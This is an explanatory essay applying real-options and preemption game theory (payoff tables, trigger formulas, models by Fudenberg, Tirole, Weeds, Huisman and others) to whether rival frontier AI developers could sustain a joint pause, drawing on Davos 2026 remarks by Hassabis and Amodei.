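# Can the value of waiting make a joint pause stable among rival AI developers?

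## What joint waiting is and what would make it stable

In a joint pause, rival developers of artificial intelligence (AI) all hold back from the same step at the same time. The rivals here are the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable ones in existence. In January 2026 the heads of two of these companies talked about slowing down while at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. A Bloomberg interviewer asked one of them, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing to pause work on bigger models. "I think so," he said, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), which reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. Hassabis added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use without worldwide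 agreement on at least some minimum standards.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, shared a stage with Hassabis the same week. Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good for society, and Amodei, who expects human-level systems sooner, said he preferred Hassabis's timelines. When the moderator pointed out that Amodei could just slow down, he answered, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the remaining competition would be between himself and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

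The economists Fudenberg and Koh open their model of an AI race in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with these remarks, and infer that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do too. They also attribute "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world" to Amodei, as does Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. The transcripts from the Forum and in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) instead give the line to Hassabis, who was replying to a hope that progress might take a little longer. The misattribution matters somewhat because Amodei's own remarks distinguish a rival he thinks he could settle with from rivals he thinks he could not.

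It is hard to know how far to trust such statements. Wright's comment, also carried by New Savanna, was that Hassabis's answer is easy to give when nobody expects all the other players to agree. A developer that advocates a pause also might not keep to it once its rivals have stopped. A contract might not solve this problem. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported that it was unclear whether antitrust enforcers would allow AI companies to coordinate their pace. So the useful question is whether continuing to wait could be in each developer's interest without anyone to enforce it. "Joint waiting" covers both a pause that rivals agree on and one that each keeps for its own reasons.

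### What a developer can put off

A developer can delay training a model, using the finished model inside the company, or releasing it to the public. Each of these steps is hard to undo, for different reasons.

A training run occupies a very large number of specialised chips for weeks or months. The developer can halt it and restart later from a saved copy, so a halt delays the run but loses little of the work. But the money and chip time already spent cannot be recovered, and the company cannot unlearn what it found out about which methods work. A finished run also produces the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. Anyone who obtains that file can copy it.

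Internal use begins when employees put the model to work, before any customer has seen it. Amodei said in Davos that this speeds up development because models that are good at coding and AI research help produce the next generation of models. Switching such a model off does not remove the code it wrote or undo the head start it gave its successor. If the model was unsafe and had access to the company's systems, it may already have caused harm.

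A company can partly reverse a public release if it runs the model on its own computers, because it can cut off access. It cannot undo what users did in the meantime or erase what competitors learned by studying the model's answers. If the company published the weights for download, it cannot recall the model at all.

It therefore matters which step the rivals agree to delay. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed that developers share new models with a US standards body 30 days before launch, and that the frontier companies coordinate a slowdown if major risks come to light, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. Those 30 days fall after training has finished. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so delaying only the release would not reduce it. Each company could also keep training and using its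 models internally during a release-only pause, and come out of it further ahead than it went in.

### The option to decide later

Economists use the term "real option" for the right, but not the obligation, to take a costly step that is hard to undo. A developer with a model ready for release has a real option. If it releases the model today, it acts on its best guess about whether the model is safe. If it waits for more evidence, it can release the model if the evidence suggests it is safe and hold it back if the evidence suggests it is unsafe, avoiding the worst outcomes while keeping the good ones. The waiting value is what the developer gains from being able to decide later.

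Waiting has no value if the step can be reversed without loss, because the developer could then move now and correct any mistake afterwards. It also has no value if no evidence arrives during the wait, or if no possible evidence would change the decision. A pause in which nobody runs safety tests therefore has very little waiting value. Waiting can be valuable even to a purely self-interested developer, because a release that goes badly wrong loses the company money and customers.

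Waiting also costs the developer the profit it would have earned from the model in the meantime. The net gain from waiting is the waiting value minus this forgone profit. A company without rivals waits whenever the net gain is positive.

With a rival, a developer has to compare three payoffs:

- what it gets by moving first, while the rival is still waiting;
- what it gets by being left behind, when the rival moves and it does not;
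- what it gets if both go on waiting together.

The extra profit from moving before the rival, compared with moving at the same time, is the first-mover gain.

### How waiting value changes the game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once between waiting and moving. The numbers are illustrative units of profit. If both move now, each gets 4. If only one moves, it gets 7, a first-mover gain of 3, and the other gets 1. If both wait, they move together later with better information, and each gets 4 plus the net gain from waiting, which is what remains after subtracting the 2 in profit forgone during the wait.

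The first case has a waiting value of 3, so the net gain is 1 and the payoff from waiting together is 5. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B waits | B moves |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **A moves** | 7, 1 | 4, 4 |

A does better by moving whether B waits (7 against 5) or moves (4 against 1). B faces the same payoffs, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both move and get 4 each, although each would get 5 if both waited.

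The waiting value might rise to 6, perhaps because a much more informative safety test is coming. If nothing else changes, the net gain becomes 4 and waiting together yields 8.

| | B waits | B moves |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 8, 8 | 1, 7 |
| **A moves** | 7, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B moves, A still does better by moving. But if B waits, A now does better by waiting too (a payoff of 8 rather than 7). Game theorists call this kind of coordination game a stag hunt. Keeping the pause is in each developer's own interest as long as it believes the other will keep it too.

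Joint waiting can last only if each developer's payoff from waiting together is at least as large as its payoff from moving alone. Both payoffs include the 4 that each developer would get if they moved together at once. Subtracting that 4 from each gives the central test, which is whether the net gain from waiting is at least as large as the first-mover gain. In the example, the waiting value must be at least 5 to pass. If the waiting value is below 2, the net gain is negative, and neither developer would want a pause even if its rival offered one.

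The example generously assumes that two developers who wait together each gain as much from waiting as a developer without rivals would, and that both move at once when the pause ends. It also keeps the payoff of the developer left behind at 1 in both tables, which implies that a rival's move destroys most of the value of the extra information. If the developer left behind could still expect more than 4, waiting would be the best choice in the second table whatever the rival did, and the developers would not need to coordinate.

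Transformer describes the executives at Davos as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma because each would prefer to slow down but none will do so alone. That description fits both tables. In each, the developers prefer waiting together to moving together, and it is a mistake to wait while the rival moves. The tables differ only in what a developer does once its rival is already waiting. Hassabis's "I think so" does not settle that, since a company in the first table would also advocate a pause that somebody else enforced. Amodei's remarks read more naturally as a mixture, with something like the first table between the United States and China and something like the second between Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though this is an interpretation and he did not use those terms.

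Fudenberg and Koh find the same divide using a different model, in which each advance raises a firm's profit but also the chance of a disaster that permanently ends all firms' profits. When the risk is low relative to the profit from advancing, a firm prefers to keep going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops, so the firms face a coordination problem. The value of waiting plays no part in this result, because the firms know from the start how risk rises with the technology and a firm that stops can never restart. The result therefore supports the claim that a race can change from one type of game to the other, but it is not evidence that the value of learning more is large enough to cause that change.

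### Three senses of "stable"

In the weakest sense, a joint pause is stable if it is an equilibrium, meaning that no developer gains by departing from it alone. In the second table, waiting together is an equilibrium, but so is moving together, because a developer that waited alone would see its payoff fall from 4 to 1. A pause that is stable in this sense could therefore continue once it existed, but it might never start. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing until disaster strikes can also be an equilibrium when firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped.

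A stricter sense of stability, called subgame-perfect equilibrium, requires the arrangement to hold after every possible later event, including those nobody expects. It rules out threats and promises that a developer would not want to carry out when the time came. The threat "If you resume, we will resume" meets this standard in both tables, because a developer whose rival has resumed gets 4 by resuming too and 1 by continuing to wait.

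What the developers learn during the pause is a greater threat to its stability. Suppose that halfway through, the safety tests have answered most of the open questions and the value of further waiting has dropped from 6 to 4. The net gain is then 2, the first-mover gain is still 3, and the developers are back in a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that foresees this has a reason to move shortly beforehand, and its rival has a reason to move before that. A pause that passes the central test on the day it begins can therefore still collapse later.

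Fudenberg and Koh's most hopeful result concerns stability in this stronger sense. They assume that each firm sees at once when the other stops, and they identify the technology level at which advancing further is no longer worth the risk to a firm, even if its rival has stopped. A firm that stops at that level knows that its rival will notice and prefer to stop too, so neither firm advances past it in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. The result is strong partly because they assume that stopping is final. A real developer can restart, so its rival has to judge whether the stop will last.

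A pause is stable in the third sense if it holds even when each developer has some doubt that the other will wait. In the second table, suppose A thinks there is a probability p that B will wait. Waiting then gives A an expected 8p + 1(1 − p), which is 1 + 7p, and moving gives 7p + 4(1 − p), which is 4 + 3p. Waiting is better only if p is at least 3/4. A developer that is 70 per cent sure of its rival will therefore move, even though both would be better off if both waited, and both may know it. A higher waiting value lowers the confidence required. If the value is 8 instead of 6, waiting together yields 10 and the threshold falls to one half.

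So passing the central test is necessary for a stable pause but not sufficient, because the firms must also trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh study a case in which both firms would always prefer to stop if the other did, but each suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When that suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium of their model ends in disaster.

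## What waiting is worth to a developer without rivals

A developer without rivals does not have to trust others to wait, so its decision depends only on its net gain from waiting. If it had rivals, the gain from moving first would have to outweigh this net gain to justify not waiting.

Pindyck (1990) gives an example in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*. A company can build a factory for $800 that will make one widget a year forever at no running cost. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent. If the company builds now, its expected revenue is worth $1,100 in today's money, which leaves a profit of $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected profit is $386. It should therefore wait, even though building now is profitable.

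The $86 difference is the net gain from waiting. Building a year late regardless of the price would cost the company about $27, because it would miss $100 from the first widget but save about $73 by paying for the factory later. Being able to cancel if the price falls adds about $114, but only if the company can learn the new price before it builds. If it could learn the price only by building the factory, waiting would lose it about $27.

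Waiting is also no longer worthwhile when the project is good enough. Pindyck calculates that the company should build at once if the factory costs less than $642, or if the chance of a price rise is above 88 per cent. Similarly, a developer that is very confident in its model may have little reason to wait for more evidence.

### How good a project has to be

In the factory example, all the uncertainty disappears after a year. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (a 1982 working paper, published as a journal article in 1986), McDonald and Siegel model a project whose value keeps changing at random. The company can pay I at any time to receive a project worth V on that day. It observes V and has to decide how high V must be before it invests.

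The value of waiting depends on the interest rate r, the volatility s (the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in V) and the yearly rate y at which delay loses value. Pindyck compares y to the dividends an investor misses by holding an option on a share instead of the share itself. For a developer, y would include the profit it could be earning from the model and the value the model loses as technology advances.

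The option to invest is worth A × V^b, where A is a constant and b measures how steeply the option's value rises with V. At the trigger value, V*, the company is indifferent between investing and holding on, so A × V*^b must equal V* − I. The two values must also rise at the same rate there, or the company could do better by moving a little earlier or later. Together these requirements give

V* = [b / (b − 1)] × I

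b = 1/2 − (r − y)/s² + √{[(r − y)/s² − 1/2]² + 2r/s²}

The table works out this formula for four illustrative cases.

| Interest rate r | Volatility s | Loss from delay y | b | Trigger, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20% | 4% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4% | 40% | 4% | 1.37 | 3.73 |
| 4% | 40% | 20% | 3.16 | 1.46 |
| 4% | 40% | 100% | 13.04 | 1.08 |

In the first case, a developer considering a $1 billion training run should wait until the resulting model is worth $2 billion. It would turn down, for now, a run with an expected profit of $900 million. Doubling the volatility raises the threshold to $3.73 billion, because the developer gains if the value rises a long way but can decline to invest if it falls. Also raising y to 20 per cent lowers the threshold to $1.46 billion, less than in the first case. In the last case, delay destroys half of a project's present value in about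 eight months, so the developer needs only an 8 per cent margin over cost to invest.

McDonald and Siegel also find that even if a project's value is likely to fall by 25 per cent over the next year, it can be right to wait until that value exceeds the cost by as much as 20 per cent. They then add the possibility that the value suddenly drops to zero, perhaps because somebody introduces a better product. This has the same effect as a higher interest rate. Under the assumptions of the first case, a 20 per cent yearly chance of such a drop lowers the trigger from 2 to 1.33 times cost.

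A higher interest rate can raise or lower the trigger, depending on what is held fixed. McDonald and Siegel hold the project's expected growth fixed and find that a higher rate lowers the trigger, because it makes waiting less worthwhile. Pindyck holds y fixed and finds that a higher rate raises the trigger.

The volatility in the formula covers all news about the project's value, including news about customers, prices and computing costs, so these triggers don't directly measure the case for a safety pause. A developer could have very uncertain revenue and still learn nothing about safety while it waited. In the formula, information also arrives continuously and without effort or expense, whereas somebody has to design and run a safety test.

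### Do the conditions hold for frontier AI?

Waiting has value only if the step is hard to undo, the developer can learn more without taking it, and what it learns could change its decision. How well frontier AI meets these conditions depends a good deal on which step the developer delays.

A training run is the closest match to Pindyck's factory, since the developer cannot recover what it has spent. The developer can stop a run partway, but that is not a good reason to treat starting one as harmless. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1987) finds that when a company can adjust a project as it goes, greater uncertainty holds back its spending even more.

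The trigger formula fits a release badly. Launching a finished model costs little compared with training it, so a rule that compares the model's value with the launch cost would nearly always favour going ahead. The irreversible part of a release is the harm it causes. Waiting protects against all the harm that could follow from publishing the weights, but if the developer hosts the model itself, waiting protects only against harm done before it withdraws access.

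The condition about information tends to favour a later pause. Before training, a developer can study smaller models and do general safety research, but it can test the actual system only once training has finished. A month's delay before release should therefore reveal more about that system than a month's delay before training. But a release-only pause does nothing about dangers inside the company, so it may protect the developer less well than an earlier pause, even if the developer learns more from it.

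Finally, the evidence has to be able to change the developer's decision. Suppose a company would release a model unless it thought the chance of a serious flaw was above 10 per cent, and it currently puts that chance at 2 per cent. A test that could raise the estimate to 5 per cent at most has no waiting value, even if the result would interest researchers. A test that could raise it above 10 per cent also has no waiting value if the company has promised customers a release date and will keep it whatever the result.

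### Learning slowly, and learning by doing

The best-known economic argument for going slowly with AI is about society, not a single developer. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine a planner who decides when each sector of the economy should switch to a new technology. The technology speeds up output growth but may turn out to have many harmful uses, in which case some sectors would be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, the planner becomes more confident and lets more sectors switch.

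In the paper's numerical example, the planner initially estimates a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will ever occur. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2 per cent a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 per cent. Faster growth slows adoption because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and because a short delay matters less when the future benefits are large.

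These delays are very long only because the planner learns very slowly. Under the example's assumptions, a year without a disaster lowers the planner's estimate only from 20 per cent to about 19.2 per cent. A developer that paused for a few months and only watched for something to go wrong would learn almost nothing. A short pause is worth much only if tests produce evidence far faster.

Acemoglu and Lensman also show why a private company would adopt sooner than society would want, even without a competitor in its own sector. The company follows the same rule as the planner but counts only the damage it would bear itself. In the slower-growth example, the planner would wait about 40 years before letting a sector adopt if the potential damage were four times the sector's output. A company that bore half that damage would adopt after about 29 years.

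The argument assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, finds that if harms come to light only through use, the case for delay can become a case for faster adoption.

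Gans's planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Suppose that in each period full adoption brings a benefit of 1 and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 3. These payoffs are invented. The planner puts the chance of harm at 35 per cent and values the second period at 0.9 of the first. Without the chance to learn, full adoption would have an expected value of −0.05 per period, so the planner would never adopt. The table gives the best choice when learning is possible, with its total expected value in brackets. The laboratory in the second row always detects harm.

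| How harm comes to light | Adoption can be undone | Adoption cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use, and faster with wider use | Adopt fully now (0.54) | Adopt at 46% of full scale now (0.09) |
| In a laboratory, without any use | Wait one period (0.59) | Wait one period (0.59) |

In the top left cell, the planner accepts a small expected loss in the first period to learn whether the technology is safe, then continues only if it is. When adoption is permanent, the planner does better with a partial trial, because full adoption would reveal any harm too late to act on it. If laboratory testing is good enough, waiting is best in both cases, because the planner can get the same information without exposing anyone to the harm.

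Whether delay is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on what laboratory tests can detect. Gans doubts that they can detect enough when people change their behaviour in response to AI. For example, a test might show that a model can do a student's homework, but not how students and schools would adapt over several years. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, also lists misinformation and job losses among the harms that are hard to assess without real use.

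This argument is strong when harms build up gradually and a government or company can reverse them. It is much weaker for a sudden and permanent catastrophe, because nobody could use what they learned from it. Gans mostly sets such catastrophes aside as a concern about future artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than the prediction software he has in mind. His result gives a developer a reason to release some products before it has answered every question, but not a reason to release a model to find out whether that model is catastrophically dangerous.

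A limited trial may offer some of the benefits of both deploying and waiting. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to identify harms early enough to limit the damage. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, works out when such a trial is worthwhile for a company that buys AI. The company can deploy a system fully, wait, or run a pilot that builds know-how and leaves the main decision for later. The pilot is better than waiting if and only if the expected value of that know-how exceeds the pilot's cost.

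A developer could copy this approach by giving a small group of users early access. But Tewari, who works at a venture investor, assumes that the most a company can lose from a pilot is the money it spent on the pilot. That assumption is wrong for a developer if one of the early users could steal the model or cause serious harm with it.

### What a delay costs

A developer that postpones a release has to keep paying for research in the meantime. *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022) includes this cost in a real-options model of one company or state agency trying to develop AGI. At every moment, the developer can launch what it has, continue research and launch later, or give up. Breakthroughs and public backlashes make the potential profit jump up or down without warning.

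Gries and Naudé find that more frequent or larger jumps (breakthroughs or backlashes) have no general effect on when a developer launches. The developer launches earlier if breakthroughs sufficiently outweigh backlashes, and Gries and Naudé warn that it may then release an imperfect and perhaps unsafe prototype. A developer's own uncertainty is therefore not enough to make it cautious.

They also conclude that AGI would take too much time and money for most private entrepreneurs, leaving it to governments and very large companies. They think a race among so few contenders might be easier to avoid than people had supposed. But they never put actual figures for costs or profits into the model, so the claim about affordability is more a conjecture than a finding. The model also subtracts all past research spending from the value of a launch. That makes sense when a company is deciding whether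 to begin the programme. Once the AI system is finished, the money is gone whether or not the company releases the system, so only future costs should affect the decision.

Pausing also costs a developer the value of the work its chips could have done in the meantime and the value they lose as newer chips appear, but not the money it has already paid for them. If the developer can use the chips to serve existing customers, rent them out or run safety tests, a pause wastes much less. A new model takes some of its sales from the developer's older ones, so delaying it costs only the additional profit it would have brought in.

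The effect of waiting on staff is harder to quantify. The developer must keep paying them, and some may leave if they cannot do the work they came for. Pindyck points out that a company's investment opportunities come partly from its technological knowledge and managerial resources. If the people who know how to train the next model leave, the developer loses part of the option it was waiting to use.

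Suppose a finished model is worth $9 billion if it is sound, and each year of delay costs $1.8 billion in lost profit and idle resources, so y is 20 per cent, as in the third case of the trigger table. A three-month wait then costs $450 million. Suppose also that three months of testing would settle whether the model is flawed, and that releasing a flawed model would cost the company $5 billion more than testing it and holding it back. If p is the chance of a flaw, waiting is worthwhile when p × $5 billion exceeds (1 − p) × $450 million, or when p is above about 8 per cent. This threshold would be higher if the tests could miss a flaw. It would fall to just under 6 per cent if the developer could cut the cost of the delay to $300 million by putting idle chips and staff to other uses.

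With a 15 per cent chance of a flaw and the original cost of delay, the net gain from waiting is about $370 million, so a developer with no rivals would wait. If it had a rival in the same position, and each could still gain this much by waiting together, the pause would pass the central test only if the first-mover gain were no more than that amount.

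## How the risk of being beaten erodes waiting value

A developer can lose much of the value of waiting as soon as a rival moves. It may therefore move before the evidence arrives, only to keep the rival from moving first, which economists call preemption.

The standard analysis is Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*. In their model, two identical firms can each adopt a new technology once, and neither can reverse its decision to adopt. The cost of adopting falls over time, so both have a reason to delay, but the first to adopt earns extra profit until the other follows.

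Suppose both firms plan to adopt on 1 December. If leading pays more than adopting together, either firm would do better to adopt on 30 November. Its rival can work this out, and would rather adopt on 29 November than be left behind. The same reasoning applies to every earlier date on which leading pays more than following. It stops only at a date so early, and an adoption cost so high, that leading pays no more than following. One firm adopts then and the other follows much later. The cost of adopting early has cancelled the extra profit from leading, which Fudenberg and Tirole call rent equalization.

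The unravelling depends on firms being able to change their plans. In an earlier model by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, firms committed to their adoption dates at the outset and did not preempt each other. A developer that announces a release date can still bring it forward, so the announcement is not that kind of commitment.

### Two developers and one upgrade

An example with invented numbers shows how far the unravelling goes. Two developers already sell AI models, and each can pay a one-off cost of 1 for a major upgrade. Y is what each developer would be worth if neither ever upgraded. It starts low and moves randomly as the market changes. The upgrade multiplies profits as follows:

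- 1 for each developer if neither has moved;
- 0.5 for a developer left behind;
- 1.6 for each developer if both have moved;
- x for a developer that leads alone.

The interest rate and the yearly loss from delay are both 4 per cent, and volatility is 20 per cent. With these values, b, the exponent in the trigger formula for a firm without rivals, is 2. A developer left behind can follow at any time, at the same cost, and then earns as much as the leader.

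The follower's decision comes first, because the leader has to anticipate it. Following raises its multiple from 0.5 to 1.6, so the usual formula tells it to follow when Y reaches [b / (b − 1)] × 1/1.1, or 1.82. Two developers that move together raise their multiples only from 1 to 1.6, so their best joint moment is later, at [b / (b − 1)] × 1/0.6, or 3.33. While Y is below 1.82, the three possible positions are worth

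waiting together: J = Y + 0.09Y²

following: F = 0.5Y + 0.3025Y²

leading: L = xY − 1 − 0.55(x − 1.6)Y²

The last term in L is what the leader expects to lose when its rival catches up. The table gives the values for two sizes of prize.

| Y | Waiting together | Following | Leading, x = 2.4 | Leading, x = 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
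| 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.14 |
| 1.25 | 1.39 | 1.10 | 1.31 | 1.47 |
| 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.43 | 1.61 | 1.72 |

If x is 2.8, leading is worth more than waiting together once Y passes 0.87. Each developer knows that the other will be tempted to lead at that point, so each wants to move slightly sooner, and this repeats until the threshold falls to 0.57. A developer that was sure nobody would follow it would have waited until Y reached 1.11.

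At 0.57, leading and following are each worth 0.38. But each developer would be worth 0.57 if the upgrade did not exist, so the race reduces each developer's value by a third. Huisman and Kort report a similar result in *Effects of Strategic Interactions on the Option Value of Waiting* (1999). When firms preempt each other, the option to wait is worth less than it would be to a monopolist, and a firm may rationally invest in a project with a negative net present value. The option keeps its full value when firms invest jointly.

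If x is 2.4, waiting together is worth more than leading at every value of Y, so neither developer gains by breaking away alone. The developers now have to pass the central test at every moment. When Y is 1.25, for example, moving together at once is worth 1.00, and the net gain from waiting is 0.39, which exceeds the first-mover gain of 0.31. If x is 2.8, the first-mover gain is 0.47 and the pause fails.

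Preemption remains an equilibrium even when x is 2.4, because a developer that expects its rival to move next week gets more by moving this week (0.96) than by following later (0.80). When Y is 1, a developer that had to choose only once would wait whatever its rival did, since waiting beats leading if the rival waits (1.09 against 0.96) and following later beats moving at the same time if the rival moves (0.80 against 0.60). So developers that can move at any time need to trust each other even in cases where a single choice would have made trust unnecessary.

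A pause that collapses late can end worse than an early race. In *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty*, Huisman, Kort and colleagues (2004) describe two firms that are well past the point where preemption should have begun. Leading is worth 39.05, following 27.95, and moving at the same time only 14.29. Each firm wants to lead but also wants to avoid moving at the same time as the other, so in equilibrium each tries to move with probability (39.05 − 27.95)/(39.05 − 14.29), or about 45 per cent, and repeats this until at least one moves. The chance that both move together by mistake is almost 30 per cent, and each firm's average payoff is only the follower's 27.95.

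### How large a prize joint waiting can survive

Fudenberg and Tirole find that late joint adoption is an equilibrium if the gain from preemption is small enough. In the example, "small enough" has an exact value. Waiting together must be worth at least as much as leading at every Y, which requires

(x − 1)² ≤ 4 × [0.55(x − 1.6) + 0.09]

This holds for values of x from 1.6 to 2.60. Joint waiting therefore breaks down once a leader can earn more than 2.6 times its original profit, compared with 1.6 times if both have moved.

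Greater uncertainty hardly changes that limit. Raising volatility from 20 to about 33 per cent lowers b to 1.5 and raises the limit only from 2.60 to 2.64. Cutting volatility to 10 per cent lowers the limit to 2.51, and no amount of volatility can raise it above about 2.69. Volatility increases the value of waiting together, but it also increases the value of leading, because the follower waits longer and the leader keeps its advantage for longer. At about 33 per cent volatility, the follower waits until Y reaches 2.73, compared with 1.82 at 20 per cent.

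What happens to the developer left behind matters much more. When b is 2, the condition for joint waiting simplifies to

x − 1.6 ≤ 2 × (1 − profit multiple of the developer left behind)

The leader's extra profit can be at most twice the profit its move takes from its rival. If being left behind cut the rival's multiple to 0.8 instead of 0.5, the limit on x would fall from 2.6 to 2.0. The pause is therefore safer when moving first would hurt the rival more, because the rival would follow sooner and shorten the lead.

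Steg (2016), in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, proves a general version of this without assuming any particular form of uncertainty. If a rival's first move does not hurt the firm left behind, firms cannot avoid preemption wherever both would rather lead than follow. In that case, a firm gains nothing by waiting for its rival to move, since becoming a follower later only leaves it with fewer choices. Joint waiting is possible only if the first move hurts the firm left behind, and even then the gain from leading can be too large for firms to keep waiting.

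The condition explains why two models that Huisman and colleagues compare give different results. In the first, neither firm is in the market yet, so neither has any profit to lose, and preemption is the only equilibrium. In the second, both firms already earn profits that a rival's upgrade would reduce. With the same costs, volatility and profits after investing, one firm invests when demand reaches 6.26 in the first model, but both can wait until it reaches 24.63 in the second. Developers that earn a lot from their current AI models are closer to the second case, while a newcomer with no product to protect is closer to the first.

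These results depend heavily on the follower's ability to catch up. If a developer left behind in the upgrade example could never follow, joint waiting would survive only if x were no more than 1.6, meaning that leading brought no advantage. For AI, the assumption that a follower can catch up may be the most doubtful in the model. A leader that used its new system to speed up its own research could leave a rival permanently behind, and hurting the rival would then not shorten the lead.

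### When uncertainty matters more

The literature supports part of what the example suggests about prizes and uncertainty. Huisman and colleagues find that more uncertainty narrows the range of cases in which firms preempt each other. They also cite a proof by Huisman that firms preempt, however great the uncertainty, if the leader's profit is large enough. Uncertainty therefore helps sustain a joint pause, but not when the prize is too large.

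How much the value of waiting helps depends on the model. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, Weeds (2000) studies two firms that can each pay a fixed cost to start researching the same invention. The timing of discovery is random, and the first firm to succeed gets a patent while the other gets nothing. The patent's value varies randomly over time, so each firm would like to start when it is high.

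Neither firm earns anything before it starts, but a rival's start still hurts the firm left behind because the rival may make the discovery first. Waiting also becomes less valuable for that firm, since the opportunity could vanish at any moment, so it follows sooner than it would if the rival's research only lowered its chance of winning. A firm thinking of starting first knows that doing so will set off a race, and may hold back for that reason.

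Weeds finds two types of equilibrium. If leading is ever worth more than waiting together, one firm starts early and the other follows later. If it never is, that equilibrium still exists, but there are also others in which both firms wait and then start together. The table applies her formulas to a case with a 4 per cent interest rate, no expected growth in the patent's value, and research that takes one firm five years on average. Each figure is the patent value at which a project starts, as a multiple of the research cost.

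| Project | Volatility 20% | Volatility 50% |
|---|---|---|
| First firm, if rivals preempt | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Second firm, if rivals preempt | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| A firm without rivals | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| First project of two cooperating firms | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| Second project of two cooperating firms | 17.6 | 26.8 |
| Both firms, if rivals wait together | Not an equilibrium | 10.8 |

Whether joint waiting is possible here depends on volatility. At 50 per cent volatility, a firm without rivals would wait until the project was worth 4.9 times its cost, but a firm whose rival had already started would wait only until it was worth 2.0 times. The first firm to start therefore prompts its rival to start much sooner than it otherwise would. At 20 per cent the two figures are 2.0 and 1.3, so starting first shortens the rival's wait by less and is more attractive.

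Weeds's calculations show that joint waiting is also more likely when discovery is slower or the interest rate is higher. If discovery is almost immediate, the first firm starts as soon as the patent covers the cost of the research, and its option to wait is worth nothing. A pause would therefore be harder to sustain near the end of a race, when each developer thinks it is one training run away from a decisive result.

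More uncertainty does not always favour delay. Mason and Weeds (2003) study investments in which the first firm to invest has an advantage, but each firm's payoff also depends on whether others have invested. Together, these two effects can make firms invest sooner when uncertainty rises.

### Waiting longer than partners would

The table also shows that rivals can wait too long. With volatility at 50 per cent, two cooperating firms would start one project when the patent was worth 6.1 times the research cost, but rivals waiting together would start nothing until it was worth 10.8 times as much as the research. Weeds proves that rivals who wait together until their best joint moment always start later than cooperating firms would start their first project. The cooperating firms can start one project without setting off a race because they share the patent whichever project succeeds.

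When the rivals start, they start at the same time. Cooperating firms would have delayed the second project until the patent was worth 26.8 times the cost. Weeds compares the rivals' behavior to a long-distance race in which the runners stay in a pack until somebody breaks away and everyone sprints. A long, stable pause among AI developers could similarly end with several large training runs starting in the same week.

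This does not make joint waiting worse than a race. Weeds finds that if the public's benefit from the invention is proportional to the patent's value, the cooperative timing is also best for society, followed by the late race and then the early one. The calculation leaves out any harm from the invention. If a new AI model could do serious damage that more testing would prevent, some of the delay that Weeds counts as excessive would be useful.

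Some writers call this joint delay a "sleeping patent". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), which applies preemption models to the race for artificial general intelligence, uses the phrase for the equilibrium in which Weeds's firms both wait. However, Weeds's own *Sleeping Patents and Compulsory Licensing* (1999) uses it for a patent that a firm without rivals obtains but leaves unused until the market improves. The firm does the research early because it cannot predict when it will succeed and wants to have the invention ready when demand rises. This makes sense when the market is very uncertain or discovery is slow.

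A developer that trains a model and postpones its release is much like the owner of a sleeping patent, except that the patent stops anyone else from using the invention in the meantime. The developer's rival can train a similar model and release it first, so a patent holder's ability to wait is weak evidence that the developer can wait too.

### Unequal rivals

So far the rivals have been identical. Suppose instead that x is 2.4 in the upgrade example and one developer has to pay more than the other, perhaps because it has worse access to chips. The formulas that Huisman and colleagues give for unequal firms produce three outcomes:

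| Extra cost for the weaker developer | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Joint waiting is possible |
| 10% to 36% | The developers preempt each other |
| Above 36% | The stronger developer leads, without being rushed |

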